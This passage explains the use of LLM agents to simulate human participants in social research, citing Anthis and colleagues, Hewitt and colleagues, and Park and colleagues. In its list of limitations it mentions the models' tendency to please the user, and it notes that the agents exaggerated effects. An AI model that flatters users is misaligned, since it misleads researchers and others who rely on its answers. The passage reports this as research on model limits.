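This plan needs 500 residents, so the simulation saves little money the first time. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that some uses need less proof. In a pilot or an exploratory study, finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false one, because a study with people follows. The council's researchers could run their discussion with agents first, notice that the question about the main street is ambiguous, and correct it before they recruit anyone.

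Anthis and colleagues accept most of the criticisms. They list five problems: too little variety, bias against or towards particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like answers produced by processes unlike human ones, and poor performance in new situations. They think all five can be addressed. For example, they suggest asking a model to predict, as an expert, how people would respond, rather than to play a person. This may reduce the tendency to please.

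Proponents' strongest evidence is a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4's predictions of the effect sizes had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured effects, after adjusting for measurement error, compared with 0.84 for laypeople. Where expert forecasts were available, the experts did about as well as GPT-4. The study supports using language models to predict how people respond to a message. But participants in such experiments answer individually, so it provides little evidence about what happens when people answer one another.

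Anthis and colleagues recommend exploratory pilots partly for estimating effect sizes, but the interview agents exaggerated effects, which would make such estimates misleading. Pilots seem safer for finding unclear questions or unexpected reactions.

In their 2023 paper on Smallville, Park and colleagues similarly advised that agents should never substitute for real human input in studies and design. They recommended using agents for early prototypes, when participants are hard to find, and for theories that would be difficult or risky to test with people.

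Simulations would be most valuable for risky studies, but these are also the hardest to check because nobody can run the human version for comparison. Anthis and colleagues suggest testing parts of such a simulation. Researchers simulating a flood evacuation, for example, can show the same flood warning to residents and agents and compare who says they would leave.
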